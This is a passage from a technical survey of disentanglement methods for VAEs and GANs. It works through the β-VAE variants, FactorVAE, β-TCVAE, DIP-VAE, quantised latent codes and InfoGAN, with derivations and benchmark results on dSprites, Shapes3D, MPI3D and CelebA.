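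### Letting the model set β

Other researchers have tried to spare the user the choice. ControlVAE adjusts β by feedback until the KL divergence reaches a target, and DynamicVAE does the same but starts from a large β and lowers it. Both replace one setting with several. Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025), in *L-VAE*, make the weights of the two loss terms trainable. If $R$ is the reconstruction loss and $K$ the KL divergence, their loss is

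$$\frac{R}{a}+\frac{K}{b}+a+b,$$

and the ratio $a/b$ plays the part of β. The last two terms stop training from making $a$ and $b$ so large that the first two vanish.

For given $R$ and $K$, the best weights are $a=\sqrt R$ and $b=\sqrt K$, so the learned β tends towards $\sqrt{R/K}$. This value depends only on the relative size of the two losses, not on how well the factors are disentangled. A data set with four times the reconstruction loss and the same KL divergence would get twice the β, even if a different value would disentangle its factors better.

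The learned values were 1.39 on dSprites, 1.05 on MPI3D, 2.34 on Falcor3D and 0.95 on Isaac3D. The table lists the mutual information gap, a disentanglement score with a maximum of 1, followed by the reconstruction error in brackets. The σ-VAE learns only the decoder's noise variance.

| Model | dSprites | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.11 (12.5) | 0.16 (11.2) | 0.04 (215.0) | 0.07 (13.4) |
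| β-VAE | 0.30 (25.0) | 0.16 (15.3) | 0.07 (105.2) | 0.22 (17.1) |
| ControlVAE | 0.34 (28.0) | 0.13 (14.3) | 0.06 (187.4) | 0.13 (27.5) |
| DynamicVAE | 0.31 (31.6) | 0.12 (15.8) | 0.06 (216.9) | 0.13 (35.6) |
| σ-VAE | 0.10 (29.2) | 0.03 (5.4) | 0.04 (78.8) | 0.05 (23.1) |
| L-VAE | 0.30 (21.1) | 0.16 (10.8) | 0.05 (98.0) | 0.17 (13.0) |

L-VAE reconstructed images better than the β-VAE on all four datasets. On the disentanglement score, it tied with the β-VAE on two datasets and scored lower on the other two. Five other measures ranked the methods inconsistently. The experimenters tried only two β values, 2 and 4, for the β-VAE. They also used the true factors to choose every model's batch size and training length, so L-VAE does not remove the need for labels.

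More surprisingly, Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues found that values of β below 1 tended to give both better disentanglement and better reconstructions on MPI3D. On Isaac3D, the disentanglement score also fell as β rose. Higgins and colleagues had concluded that disentanglement generally needs a β above 1. The linear case makes exceptions plausible, because β matters there only in combination with the assumed noise, so a β of 1 may already be too high for a decoder that assumes too much noise.

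### Diffusion and flow decoders

Another approach uses a second model to supply the detail that a disentangled code lacks. *Denoising Multi-β VAE* (Uppal, Takida and colleagues, 2025) trains a single VAE for a range of β. The encoder and decoder both receive β as an input, and the loss weights reconstruction by $1-\beta$ and the KL divergence by $\beta$. With these weights, $\beta=0$ gives a plain autoencoder, $\beta=0.5$ gives an ordinary VAE, and $\beta=0.8$ corresponds to $\beta=4$ on the usual scale.

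They then train a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into data through many small corrections. Here it starts from the high-β latents instead and moves step by step to the $\beta=0$ latents, which the decoder can turn into a sharp image. A user can change an attribute in the high-β latents and let the diffusion model fill in the rest.

On CelebA, the model achieved a Fréchet Inception distance of 17.9, compared with 99.8 for a β-VAE. This metric measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The model also disentangled the labelled attributes better, scoring 0.378 against 0.088. On Cars3D, Shapes3D and MPI3D, it performed about as well as methods designed only for disentanglement.

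A sharp image may still differ from the original, though. If the high-β code has lost the pattern of someone's earrings, the diffusion model can only draw plausible earrings. Uppal and colleagues give all latents the same posterior variance at a given β, and rotating such a posterior doesn't change its shape. Rolínek's mechanism therefore cannot explain any alignment of the axes in their disentanglement results, which must come from the architecture, the data or some other part of the procedure.

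Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026), in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, train the two parts together. Flow matching trains a network to output a velocity that carries a random starting point to an image along a continuous path. The starting point is normally pure noise. In this method it has two parts, a latent vector $z$ that a VAE encoder infers from the image, and noise $\varepsilon$ that leaves room for the remaining detail. For an image $x_1$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, the network learns from points on the straight line

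$$x_t=(1-t)\,(z,\varepsilon)+t\,x_1.$$

The same network computes the velocity along the path and the mean of $z$ at its end, where $t=1$ and the input is the finished image. The loss adds the usual reconstruction and KL terms to the flow-matching term, so that $z$ stays informative and close to a prior that users can sample from. That prior is a mixture of normal distributions, which lets the latents form clusters. Sumba and colleagues report that the latents are useful for disentanglement and clustering, and that sample quality is competitive with ordinary flow matching.

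## Penalising dependence between latents directly

A β-VAE multiplies the whole KL divergence from posterior to prior by β, although only part of that divergence comes from dependence between latents. Two groups penalised this part separately. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) introduced FactorVAE, and *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced β-TCVAE. The two methods have equivalent objectives but estimate the dependence differently.

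### Three parts of the KL divergence

Let $q(z)$ be the aggregated posterior and $q(z_j)$ the distribution of latent $j$ alone. Averaged over the data, the KL divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]=I(x;z)+TC(z)+\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)).$$

This follows from writing the divergence as the average of $\log q(z\mid x)-\log p(z)$, adding and subtracting $\log q(z)$ and $\sum_j\log q(z_j)$, and grouping the logarithms into three ratios. The prior must have independent coordinates. The term $I(x;z)$ is the information that a code carries about its image, $TC(z)$ is the total correlation of the sampled latents, and the final sum measures how far each latent's marginal distribution is from a standard normal.

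The split explains why the KL divergence reached 23.8 nats in the capacity experiment on dSprites, although 13.5 are enough to specify an image. At least 10.3 of these nats came from dependence between latents or from a mismatch with the prior.

Suppose two latents encode the same property. Their posterior means are always equal and follow a normal distribution with variance 0.8 across the data, while each posterior has variance 0.2. The sampled latents then have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ have a total correlation of $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, which is 0.51 nats here. The table compares the penalty in a β-VAE with the penalty when only the total correlation has a weight of 4.

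| Part of the divergence | Nats | Penalty at β = 4 | Penalty with weight 4 on total correlation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the image | 1.10 | 4.39 | 1.10 |
| Total correlation | 0.51 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Mismatch of single latents with the prior | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.61 | 6.44 | 3.14 |

About two thirds of the β-VAE's penalty falls on information that the decoder could use to draw the image. Raising β therefore encourages the encoder to discard that information, even when the latents are already independent. Kim and Mnih argue that disentangling may not require penalising this information, since InfoGAN rewards information in some of its latents.

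FactorVAE leaves the ordinary ELBO intact and subtracts a multiple of the total correlation:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Factor}}=\text{ELBO}-\gamma\,TC(z).$$

β-TCVAE gives the total correlation in the split a weight of β and the other two parts a weight of 1. Since the ELBO already contains the total correlation once, this is the same objective with $\beta=\gamma+1$.

$TC(z)$ is hard to compute. The aggregated posterior is a mixture with one normal distribution per training image, so for dSprites, computing its density at a single point requires evaluating all 737,280 posteriors. Sampling from the mixture is easy, however, since it only requires encoding a random training image and drawing a code from that image's posterior.

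### FactorVAE: a classifier for shuffled codes

FactorVAE uses samples to train a classifier $D$, which estimates the probability that a code is real rather than shuffled. Each training step has four parts:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw a code for each.
2. Update the encoder and decoder on the ELBO minus $\gamma\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$, averaged over the batch.
3. Encode a second batch, and shuffle the values of each latent separately among its codes. This keeps the distribution of each latent but breaks the dependence between them.
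4. Update $D$ to distinguish the first batch's codes from the shuffled ones.

The best possible classifier outputs $D=q/(q+\bar q)$, where $\bar q(z)=\prod_j q(z_j)$ is the distribution of shuffled codes. Its odds $D/(1-D)$ equal $q/\bar q$, so the average log-odds over real codes is the total correlation. For the redundant pair above, this classifier would give the code (1, 1) a 72% probability of being real and the code (1, −1) a 3% probability. Its log-odds would average 0.51 over real codes.

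Kim and Mnih used a classifier with six layers of 1,000 units. They found training stable with ten latents and batches of 64, and attribute this to the small number of dimensions and the overlap between real and shuffled codes. Image GANs lack both advantages. The classifier consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ.

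Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with the β-VAE on dSprites, averaging ten runs per setting. To score disentanglement, they held one factor fixed, found the latent that varied least, and measured how accurately a majority-vote classifier could identify the factor from that latent. At a reconstruction error of about 45, FactorVAE ($\gamma=40$) scored about 0.82 and the β-VAE ($\beta=4$) about 0.73. Both models usually found position and scale but struggled with orientation and shape.

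On Shapes3D, FactorVAE and $\beta$-VAE had similar best average scores, but FactorVAE reconstructed images better, with an error of 3,515 at $\gamma=36$ against 3,570 at $\beta=24$. This gap is more important than it looks, because when pixel values lie between black and white, the cross-entropy loss is large even for a perfect reconstruction. In many runs, both models had trouble separating shape from scale.

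FactorVAE modelled the data worse than the β-VAE on dSprites but better on Shapes3D. On dSprites, the most disentangled FactorVAE had an estimated log-likelihood of −51.9, compared with −46.1 for the β-VAE and −43.3 for an ordinary VAE. On Shapes3D, the figures were −3,520 for FactorVAE and −3,534 for the β-VAE.

Kim and Mnih also tried replacing the product of marginals with the standard normal prior, so that the penalty also pushed each latent towards a normal distribution. This version scored somewhat lower on dSprites, which suggests that it is better to penalise only dependence.

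### β-TCVAE: an estimate from the batch

Chen and colleagues avoid the second network by estimating the density $q(z)$ from the batch. A code usually lies close to the posterior of its own image and far from most others, so an average over randomly chosen images would probably omit the largest contribution. Minibatch-weighted sampling always includes it. For a batch of $M$ images from a data set of $N$, with $z^{(i)}$ a code drawn for image $x^{(i)}$, the estimate is

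$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[\log q(z)]\approx\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\Big[\frac1{NM}\sum_{m=1}^{M}q\big(z^{(i)}\mid x^{(m)}\big)\Big].$$

Applying the formula to each latent separately gives the marginal terms, and subtracting their sum from the joint term gives the total correlation.

The estimate of $\log q(z)$ is too low on average. If no two posteriors overlap, the true density at a code is its own posterior density divided by $N$. The formula also divides by $M$, so with a batch of 64 the logarithm is 4.16 nats too low. The factor $1/(NM)$ itself does not change the training gradients, because it only shifts the logarithm by a constant.

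A stratified version gives a code's own posterior a weight of $1/N$, its weight in the full data set, and spreads the rest over the posteriors of other images in the batch. The resulting estimate of $q(z)$ is unbiased, but the estimate of its logarithm is still biased. Chen and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly in preliminary experiments. In *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) later tested both on distributions with a known total correlation. The weighted version tended to underestimate the total correlation. The stratified version was fairly accurate with fewer than four latents, but overestimated small total correlations when there were more.

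The FactorVAE experiments give another reason for caution. Kim and Mnih first tried a batch estimate with codes drawn from the whole data set, but it gave negative values even with 10,000 posteriors, and a total correlation can't be negative. When they drew the codes from the batch's own posteriors, as β-TCVAE does, the trade-off was much like the β-VAE's. Chen's group got a better trade-off than the β-VAE with nearly the same estimator. Architecture may partly explain the different results, since Chen's group used fully connected networks on dSprites and Kim and Mnih used convolutional ones. It clearly mattered for FactorVAE, which did worse than the β-VAE on dSprites when Chen's group trained it with fully connected layers.

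β-TCVAE's main advantage was in typical runs. On dSprites and a set of rendered faces, it generally had the highest median mutual information gap, a score that is high when one latent holds much more information about a factor than any other. The best β-TCVAE on dSprites scored 0.53, barely above the best β-VAE at 0.50, and about half of the β-TCVAE runs could still score poorly. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on information altogether, the results did not change significantly. A weight of 1 on this term therefore seems harmless, and the damage in a β-VAE comes from multiplying it.

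### DIP-VAE: matching a covariance matrix

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, settle for a weaker property that is easy to compute. Their method, DIP-VAE, pushes a covariance matrix of the latents towards the identity matrix, which has variances of 1 and covariances of 0. By the law of total covariance,

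$$\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z]=\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}[\Sigma(x)]+\mathrm{Cov}_{p(x)}[\mu(x)],$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\Sigma(x)$ are the mean and covariance of the posterior for image $x$. The usual encoder has a diagonal $\Sigma(x)$, so any covariance between two sampled latents comes entirely from the means.

Both versions of DIP-VAE maximise

$$\text{ELBO}-\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2-\lambda_d\sum_i(C_{ii}-1)^2.$$

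In DIP-VAE I, $C$ is the covariance of the means, $\mathrm{Cov}_{p(x)}[\mu(x)]$. In DIP-VAE II, it is the covariance of the samples, $\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z]$. A batch of images is enough to estimate either one.

DIP-VAE I pushes the variance of every latent's mean towards 1, so every latent has to encode something. With ten latents and only five factors, as in dSprites, this can split a factor among several latents. DIP-VAE II lets an unneeded latent be pure noise, because noise also counts towards its variance. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend version II when there are fewer factors than latents, and expect version I to suit complex data such as CelebA. Their dSprites results include the shared-factor accuracy from the β-VAE experiments and a new score, SAP, which is the gap in how well the two most predictive latents predict each factor.

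| Model | Shared-factor accuracy (%) | SAP | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 81.3 | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 80.7 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE I, $\lambda_{od}$ = 10 | 98.7 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE II, $\lambda_{od}$ = 5 | 95.3 | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE II, $\lambda_{od}$ = 500 | 98.0 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

With the stronger penalty, DIP-VAE II nearly matched the SAP score of the β-VAE with $\beta=60$ and had 30% less reconstruction error. DIP-VAE I had the highest accuracy but a low SAP score, and its latent traversals looked less disentangled than those of the β-VAE with $\beta=60$. The dSprites runs of DIP-VAE II also included a penalty on third moments, so their results may not be due to the covariance term alone. On CelebA, DIP-VAE I had almost the same SAP score as a β-VAE with $\beta=32$, with an error of 0.090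 compared with 0.157 for the β-VAE.

### Does independence choose the axes?

A penalty on total correlation can remove redundancy without finding the factors. Rotating the earlier pair of normal latents, which have correlation 0.8, by 45 degrees gives uncorrelated latents with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and reduces their total correlation from 0.51 nats to zero. Rescaling both to variance 1 makes their joint distribution rotationally symmetric, so any further rotation leaves the total correlation at zero. Kim and Mnih give a more extreme case in which all the posteriors equal the prior, so the total correlation is zero but the code contains no information.

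Penalising total correlation can still help when the latents are not normal. If we ignore the encoder's noise and use the two uniform factors $s_1$ and $s_2$ from the PCA example as latents, the total correlation is zero and the mismatch with the prior is 0.35 nats. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees changes the total correlation to 0.31 nats and the mismatch to 0.05. The sum of the two terms is the same before and after rotation, so a β-VAE's KL term is equal for both codes at any β. Giving total correlation alone a weight of 4 raises the sum to 1.27 for the rotated code and leaves it at 0.35 for the aligned one. DIP-VAE's covariance penalty would be zero for both, because the rotated factors are dependent but uncorrelated.

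This preference disappears if the encoder first stretches each factor into a normal variable, as in the proof of the impossibility theorem. The ELBO favours such stretching because the stretching reduces the mismatch with the prior. But the latents of trained FactorVAEs had distributions clearly different from the prior. The penalty may therefore have helped align the axes in some of these models, but it cannot guarantee alignment.

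Independence can also rule out a sensible code. The cosine and sine that a β-VAE used for rotation on dSprites are uncorrelated when the angle is uniform, but they depend on each other, so a total correlation penalty discourages them. Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, instead divide the latents into groups and penalise dependence only between groups. With 12 latents in groups of two, for example, the penalty is

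$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,q(z_1,z_2)\,q(z_3,z_4)\cdots q(z_{11},z_{12})\Big).$$

They trained more than 100,000 models and found that a suitable group size nearly always gave a better ELBO than β-TCVAE, with some exceptions on dSprites. They conclude that penalising every pair of latents favours simple features. But a better ELBO doesn't imply better disentanglement, and each run lasted only 20,000 steps, compared with 300,000 for FactorVAE on dSprites.

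### Independent samples, correlated means

FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE II penalise dependence between sampled codes, not between the posterior means that serve as the representation. The means can be strongly dependent even when the samples are almost independent. Suppose two latents have identical means, with variance 0.01 across the data, and each posterior adds independent noise of variance 0.99. The samples have variance 1 and covariance 0.01, so their correlation is 0.01 and their total correlation is only 0.00005 nats, while the means have a correlation of 1 and an infinite total correlation.

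Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this for normally distributed means. If the noise levels stay between two positive limits, the total correlation of the samples has an upper bound that does not depend on how strongly the means are correlated. In their example, one latent is precise. The other is almost all noise, and its mean is a scaled-down copy of the first latent's mean. This copy gives the decoder little information, but correlation does not depend on scale, so the two means are still completely dependent.

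Locatello and colleagues measured this discrepancy in their large comparison of VAE variants. For each model they took 10,000 codes, fitted a normal distribution to them and calculated its total correlation. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation for samples but raised it for means. The exception was DIP-VAE I, whose means had a consistently low total correlation because its objective penalises their covariances directly.

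In the longer study by Locatello and colleagues, the methods followed this pattern to different degrees. In β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty reduced the total correlation of samples and substantially increased that of means. FactorVAE's samples had low total correlation on every data set except SmallNORB, but a larger γ did not lower it further, and the total correlation of its means rose less. DIP-VAE II gave nearly uncorrelated means on Shapes3D but not on dSprites or MPI3D. The fitted normal distribution captures only linear dependence, which favours DIP-VAE I. When the experimenters measured mutual information between latents instead, DIP-VAE I's values rose as well.

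These measurements show that a low penalty during training is poor evidence about the means, which are the representation people use. They do not prove that the means are badly entangled, since nearly inactive latents could account for some of the correlation. Cheng and colleagues propose also penalising the encoder's noise, so that samples stay close to the means, and report much lower total correlation in the means. They keep the summed noise variance between about 0.01 and 0.04, because without any noise the model would become an ordinary autoencoder.

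### Restricting the code itself

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the codes that the encoder can produce. It gives each latent its own short list of learned numbers and rounds the encoder's output to the nearest one. If the list for a latent is −1, 0.1 and 1.2, an output of 0.4 becomes 0.1. Two latents with five values each can form 25 codes from ten numbers. Many images share each number, so the decoder is simplest when that number means the same thing in all of them.

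Rounding has no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient at the rounded code back to the encoder's output. Two small extra losses keep the listed numbers and the encoder's outputs close together. The resulting autoencoder, QLAE, has no KL term and relies on unusually strong weight decay to favour simple mappings between codes and images.

A grid of five horizontal and five vertical positions shows why both parts matter. The aligned code needs five values per latent. A code along the two diagonals needs nine per latent and uses only 25 of the 81 combinations, so limiting each latent to a short list of values rules it out. But the scrambled code $a=x+y$, $b=x+2y$, with both sums taken modulo 5, also needs just five values per latent. Only a preference for simple mappings can exclude it. Hsu and colleagues found that good disentanglement required both quantisation and weight decay.

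On Shapes3D, QLAE scored 0.99 for modularity, meaning that almost every latent carried information about only one factor. It scored lower than β-TCVAE for compactness (0.53 against 0.62), which falls when several latents encode the same factor. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) combines quantised codes with FactorVAE's classifier to also penalise dependence between latents directly.

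Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, replace each scalar latent with a vector. Their code has $m$ slots and the form

$$z=s_1\otimes v_1+\dots+s_m\otimes v_m.$$

The symbols $s_i$ are fixed random vectors that label the slots, and the values $v_i$ come from a learned list. The operation $\otimes$ is circular convolution, which combines two vectors into one of the same length. Convolving $z$ with an approximate inverse of $s_i$ recovers $v_i$ plus noise from the other slots. A small network removes some of the noise, and the model then picks the nearest value in the list, rebuilds $z$ and decodes it into an image.

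With vectors of length $d$ and a list of $k$ values, they show under a model of the retrieval noise that the code can carry at most

$$\min\Big(\frac{md}{2}\log\big(1+\tfrac1m\big),\;m\log k\Big)$$

nats about the image. With $d=256$, nine slots and 64 values, the limit is $9\ln64\approx37$ nats. Shapes3D needs only 13.1 nats to identify an image, so at these settings a shortage of capacity would not force the model to separate its factors. A further result states that the retrieved values are approximately independent for a given image, with the randomness coming from the choice of symbols. This concerns retrieval noise, not how values vary across the data, so it does not rule out a slot that mixes two factors.

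### Where the benchmark scores stand

The early papers each promoted their own score, so their results cannot be ranked together. In more recent comparisons on common scores, restricted codes have done better than penalties on dependence. QLAE scored higher than β-TCVAE on all four data sets in the comparison by Nelson and colleagues described earlier. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues report the best combined results over four data sets on five of six scores, with a relative gain of roughly 5 to 10% over the next-best method on the main scores. A 10% gain would raise QLAE's score on MPI3D, which consists of photographs of a single robotic arm, only from 0.61 to 0.67, so that data set remains much harder than the coloured room.

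Work on penalties continues, partly because they also apply to data other than images. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, combine a target capacity $C$ with FactorVAE's penalty in a single loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]+\beta\,\big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))-C\big|+\gamma\,TC(z).$$

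Setting $C=\gamma=0$ gives the β-VAE, and setting $C=0$ and $\beta=1$ gives FactorVAE. On seven image and tabular data sets, they report a better overall balance between disentanglement and reconstruction than with five other VAEs. They argue that tables often need a larger $C$ because columns are less redundant than neighbouring pixels, so strong compression discards useful detail. The method is more flexible, but the user has to choose three settings instead of one.

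## Training an InfoGAN

To give a GAN separate controls, we can add a structured code to the generator's input, such as a variable with ten values for ten kinds of digit. But the GAN's objective doesn't reward the generator for using the code. If the other inputs supply enough randomness, the generator can match the data perfectly while producing the same distribution of images for every value of the code, so that $p_G(x\mid c)=p_G(x)$. The generator can also use the code in an entangled way, so that changing its value changes a digit's type, slant and thickness together.

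Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the generator's input into a code $c$, whose distribution the user chooses, and noise $z$, which covers all remaining variation. They then reward mutual information between the code and the generated image:

$$\min_G\max_D\;V(D,G)-\lambda\,I(c;G(z,c)).$$

Here $V$ is the ordinary GAN objective and $\lambda$ scales the reward. If the generator's output doesn't depend on the code, the second term gives no reward.

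### A bound that needs no posterior samples

Computing the mutual information exactly requires the true posterior $p(c\mid x)$, the distribution over codes that could have produced a given image. This is intractable for a neural network, so Chen and colleagues add an auxiliary network $Q(c\mid x)$ to approximate it. Writing $x$ for a generated image, and adding and subtracting $\log Q$ in the definition of mutual information, gives

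$$I(c;x)=H(c)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim p(c\mid x)}[\log Q(c'\mid x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

The last term is never negative, so the first two form a lower bound on the mutual information. The gap is the last term, which is zero when $Q$ equals the true posterior.

The bound still seems to need samples from that posterior, but training already supplies them. Each step draws a code $c$ and noise $z$ and generates an image $x$ from them. The resulting pairs have the joint distribution $p(c)\,p(x\mid c)$, which equals $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$. The code that produced an image is therefore itself a sample from the posterior for that image, and the bound becomes

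$$L_I(G,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c),\;x=G(z,c)}[\log Q(c\mid x)]+H(c).$$

Because the user fixes the code's distribution, $H(c)$ is a constant. Maximising $L_I$ therefore means training $Q$ to recover the code from the generated image and training the generator to make the code recoverable. Hsu and colleagues describe this as reconstructing latents, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs data. This reconstruction does not use the training images, and the generator's output resembles them only because the generator is also trained against the discriminator.

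A code with ten equally likely values has an entropy of $\ln10\approx2.30$ nats, which is the most information an image can carry about it. If $Q$ always gives the right value a probability of 0.9, the bound is $2.30+\ln0.9\approx2.20$. The image then determines the code completely, since the most probable value is always right. The missing 0.11 nats are the KL divergence between the true posterior, which gives the right value a probability of 1, and $Q$. If $Q$ gives every value a probability of 0.1, the bound is zero.

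### Setting up and training the networks

The user first decides how many codes to include and of what kind. A categorical code suits a factor that jumps between types, and a continuous code suits one that varies smoothly. For MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues chose one ten-way categorical code, two continuous codes uniform between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables. Each training step then does the following:

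1. Draw codes and noise, and generate a batch of images.
2. Update the discriminator to separate these images from real ones.
3. Update $Q$ to raise the log-probability of the codes that produced the images.
4. Update the generator to fool the discriminator and to raise $\lambda L_I$.

$Q$ and the discriminator share all their convolutional layers and have separate output layers, so $Q$ adds very little computation. For a categorical code, $Q$ outputs a probability for each value. For each continuous code, it outputs the mean and standard deviation of an independent normal distribution.

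Chen and colleagues recommend $\lambda=1$ for discrete codes and usually a smaller value for continuous ones, to keep the reward on the same scale as the GAN objective. The information in a continuous code has no upper limit. If $Q$ recovers a code uniform between −1 and 1 with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1, the bound is about 1.58 nats. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises the bound to 3.88 nats, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 2.30. On rendered faces, they used values of 0.1 and 0.2. The recommendation is only a starting point, though, since on rendered chairs they set $\lambda$ for the continuous code to 10 in the run that learned rotation and 0.05 in the run that learned width.

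### What the 2016 experiments found

On MNIST, the bound for the ten-way code quickly rose to its maximum of about 2.30 nats. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained $Q$ alongside an ordinary GAN, whose generator was not trained to increase the bound. The bound stayed low, which confirmed that a generator may leave a code almost unused.

The ten values of the categorical code mostly corresponded to the ten digits. Chen and colleagues trained the model without labels, then used labels to match each value to a digit, which let them use the code as a classifier with an error rate of 5%. One continuous code rotated the digits and the other changed their width. The generator also adjusted the strokes so that the digits still looked natural, and it drew recognisable digits when these codes ranged from −2 to 2, twice as far as in training.

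The other results come from latent traversals:

| Images | Codes | Properties the codes controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered faces | five continuous | horizontal angle, elevation, lighting, width of the face |
| Rendered chairs | several 20-way, one continuous | rotation or width |
| House numbers photographed from the street (SVHN) | four 10-way, and some continuous | lighting, digits beside the central one |
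| CelebA | ten 10-way | horizontal angle, glasses, hairstyle, emotion |

DC-IGN, a supervised network, had learned angle, elevation and lighting on the same faces, but not width, for which it had no labels. In CelebA, no person appears in several poses, so InfoGAN had to learn the angle from images of different people.

These traversals show that InfoGAN can learn such controls, but not how often it does. For each factor in the faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues showed whichever of five runs most resembled the earlier supervised results. They also used different learning rates and values of λ for different factors, so the rows for faces do not show one network that learned all four properties.

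Kim and Mnih later repeated the MNIST experiment and plotted five randomly chosen runs. Varying the continuous codes often changed the digit, and the traversals of the categorical code contained overlapping digits. The digit also often changed when they fixed the codes and varied only the noise, so the noise carried information that the codes should have captured. Judging runs fairly by eye would require many traversals from different starting images, random seeds and stages of training, and viewers might still disagree.

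### Mutual information does not choose the axes

Remixing the codes invertibly doesn't change the mutual information, because the original and remixed codes determine each other. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) illustrates this with two normal latents that control wall colour and floor colour in Shapes3D. After the axes are rotated, the latents are still independent and just as informative, but each one now changes both colours. The impossibility theorem therefore also applies to InfoGAN's ideal objective.

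The practical objective uses a factorised $Q$, which treats the codes as independent for any given image, and this can favour some axes. Suppose that an image determines two normal codes only approximately, with uncorrelated errors of standard deviation 0.1 and 0.3. A factorised $Q$ can represent this posterior exactly. After the axes turn by 45 degrees, each code has an error variance of 0.05 and the errors are correlated, which a factorised $Q$ cannot represent. The true information is the same, but the best possible bound falls by

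$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.05\times0.05}{0.01\times0.09}\approx0.51\text{ nats}.$$

A diagonal posterior has the same effect in a β-VAE. The preference disappears if both errors are the same size. It also disappears for discrete codes that the image determines exactly, because a posterior with no uncertainty factorises along any axes. For example, the scrambled dSprites positions $a=x+y$ and $b=x+2y$ would maximise the bound.

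According to *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2019), the standard implementation fixes $Q$'s variances at 1 to keep training stable, because the information in a continuous code can grow without limit. The appendix to the InfoGAN paper describes a learned standard deviation instead. With fixed variances, the best bound depends only on the sum of the error variances. In the example, this sum is 0.10 both before and after the rotation, so the original axes no longer give a better bound.

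Lin and colleagues also tested a $Q$ with a full covariance matrix, which can represent correlated errors. They trained a standard InfoGAN on dSprites for 288,000 steps and then switched to the new $Q$. Training became unstable, and the disentanglement score fell to 0.2, the lowest possible value with five codes. The run ended early because the covariance matrix became singular. The form of $Q$ therefore affects stability, but because training collapsed, we cannot tell whether the factorised $Q$ had helped to align the axes.

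### Asking which code two images share

Lin and colleagues respond with a test that resembles a latent traversal. Their method, InfoGAN-CR, picks one of $k$ codes at random and generates two images with the same value of that code and independent values of the others. A further network, $H$, receives both images and outputs a probability for each code being the shared one. The generator and $H$ both try to maximise

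$$L_c(G,H)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log H_i(x,x')\big],$$

where $i$ is the code that the images share. The full objective subtracts $\lambda L_I+\alpha L_c$ from the GAN objective. With five codes, random guessing gives $L_c=-\ln5\approx-1.61$, and perfect identification gives 0.

The pairs become harder during training. In one dSprites run, the codes that were not shared had to differ by at least 1.9 (the maximum is 2) for the first 120,000 batches, and could take any values afterwards. This schedule gave better scores than using either kind of pair throughout.

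In principle, the test has the same weakness as mutual information. If the images determine a remixed set of codes, an ideal $H$ can recover the codes from both images and check which code matches. A code that moves a heart diagonally would pass as easily as one that moves it sideways. Any benefit must therefore come from the limits of real networks, which may recognise simple and distinctive changes more easily.

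On dSprites, Kim and Mnih's disentanglement score, averaged over 50 runs, improved from 0.82 with a well-tuned InfoGAN to 0.88 with InfoGAN-CR. On a set of rendered teapots, the new test raised this score from 0.76 to 0.82 but lowered four of the six other scores. The mutual information term also seems necessary. An earlier method without it, which used pairs that shared all codes but one, scored only 0.39 on dSprites.

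Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, also use pairs that differ in a single latent, and train a network to predict which latent $d$ changed. The reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between $d$ and the two images:

$$I(x_1,x_2;d)\ge H(d)+\mathbb{E}[\log q(d\mid x_1,x_2)].$$

Their generator feeds the latents into several layers as style settings, which makes training more stable. They report better disentanglement than with InfoGAN, whereas the earlier method with similar pairs scored low. The architecture may account for part of the difference.

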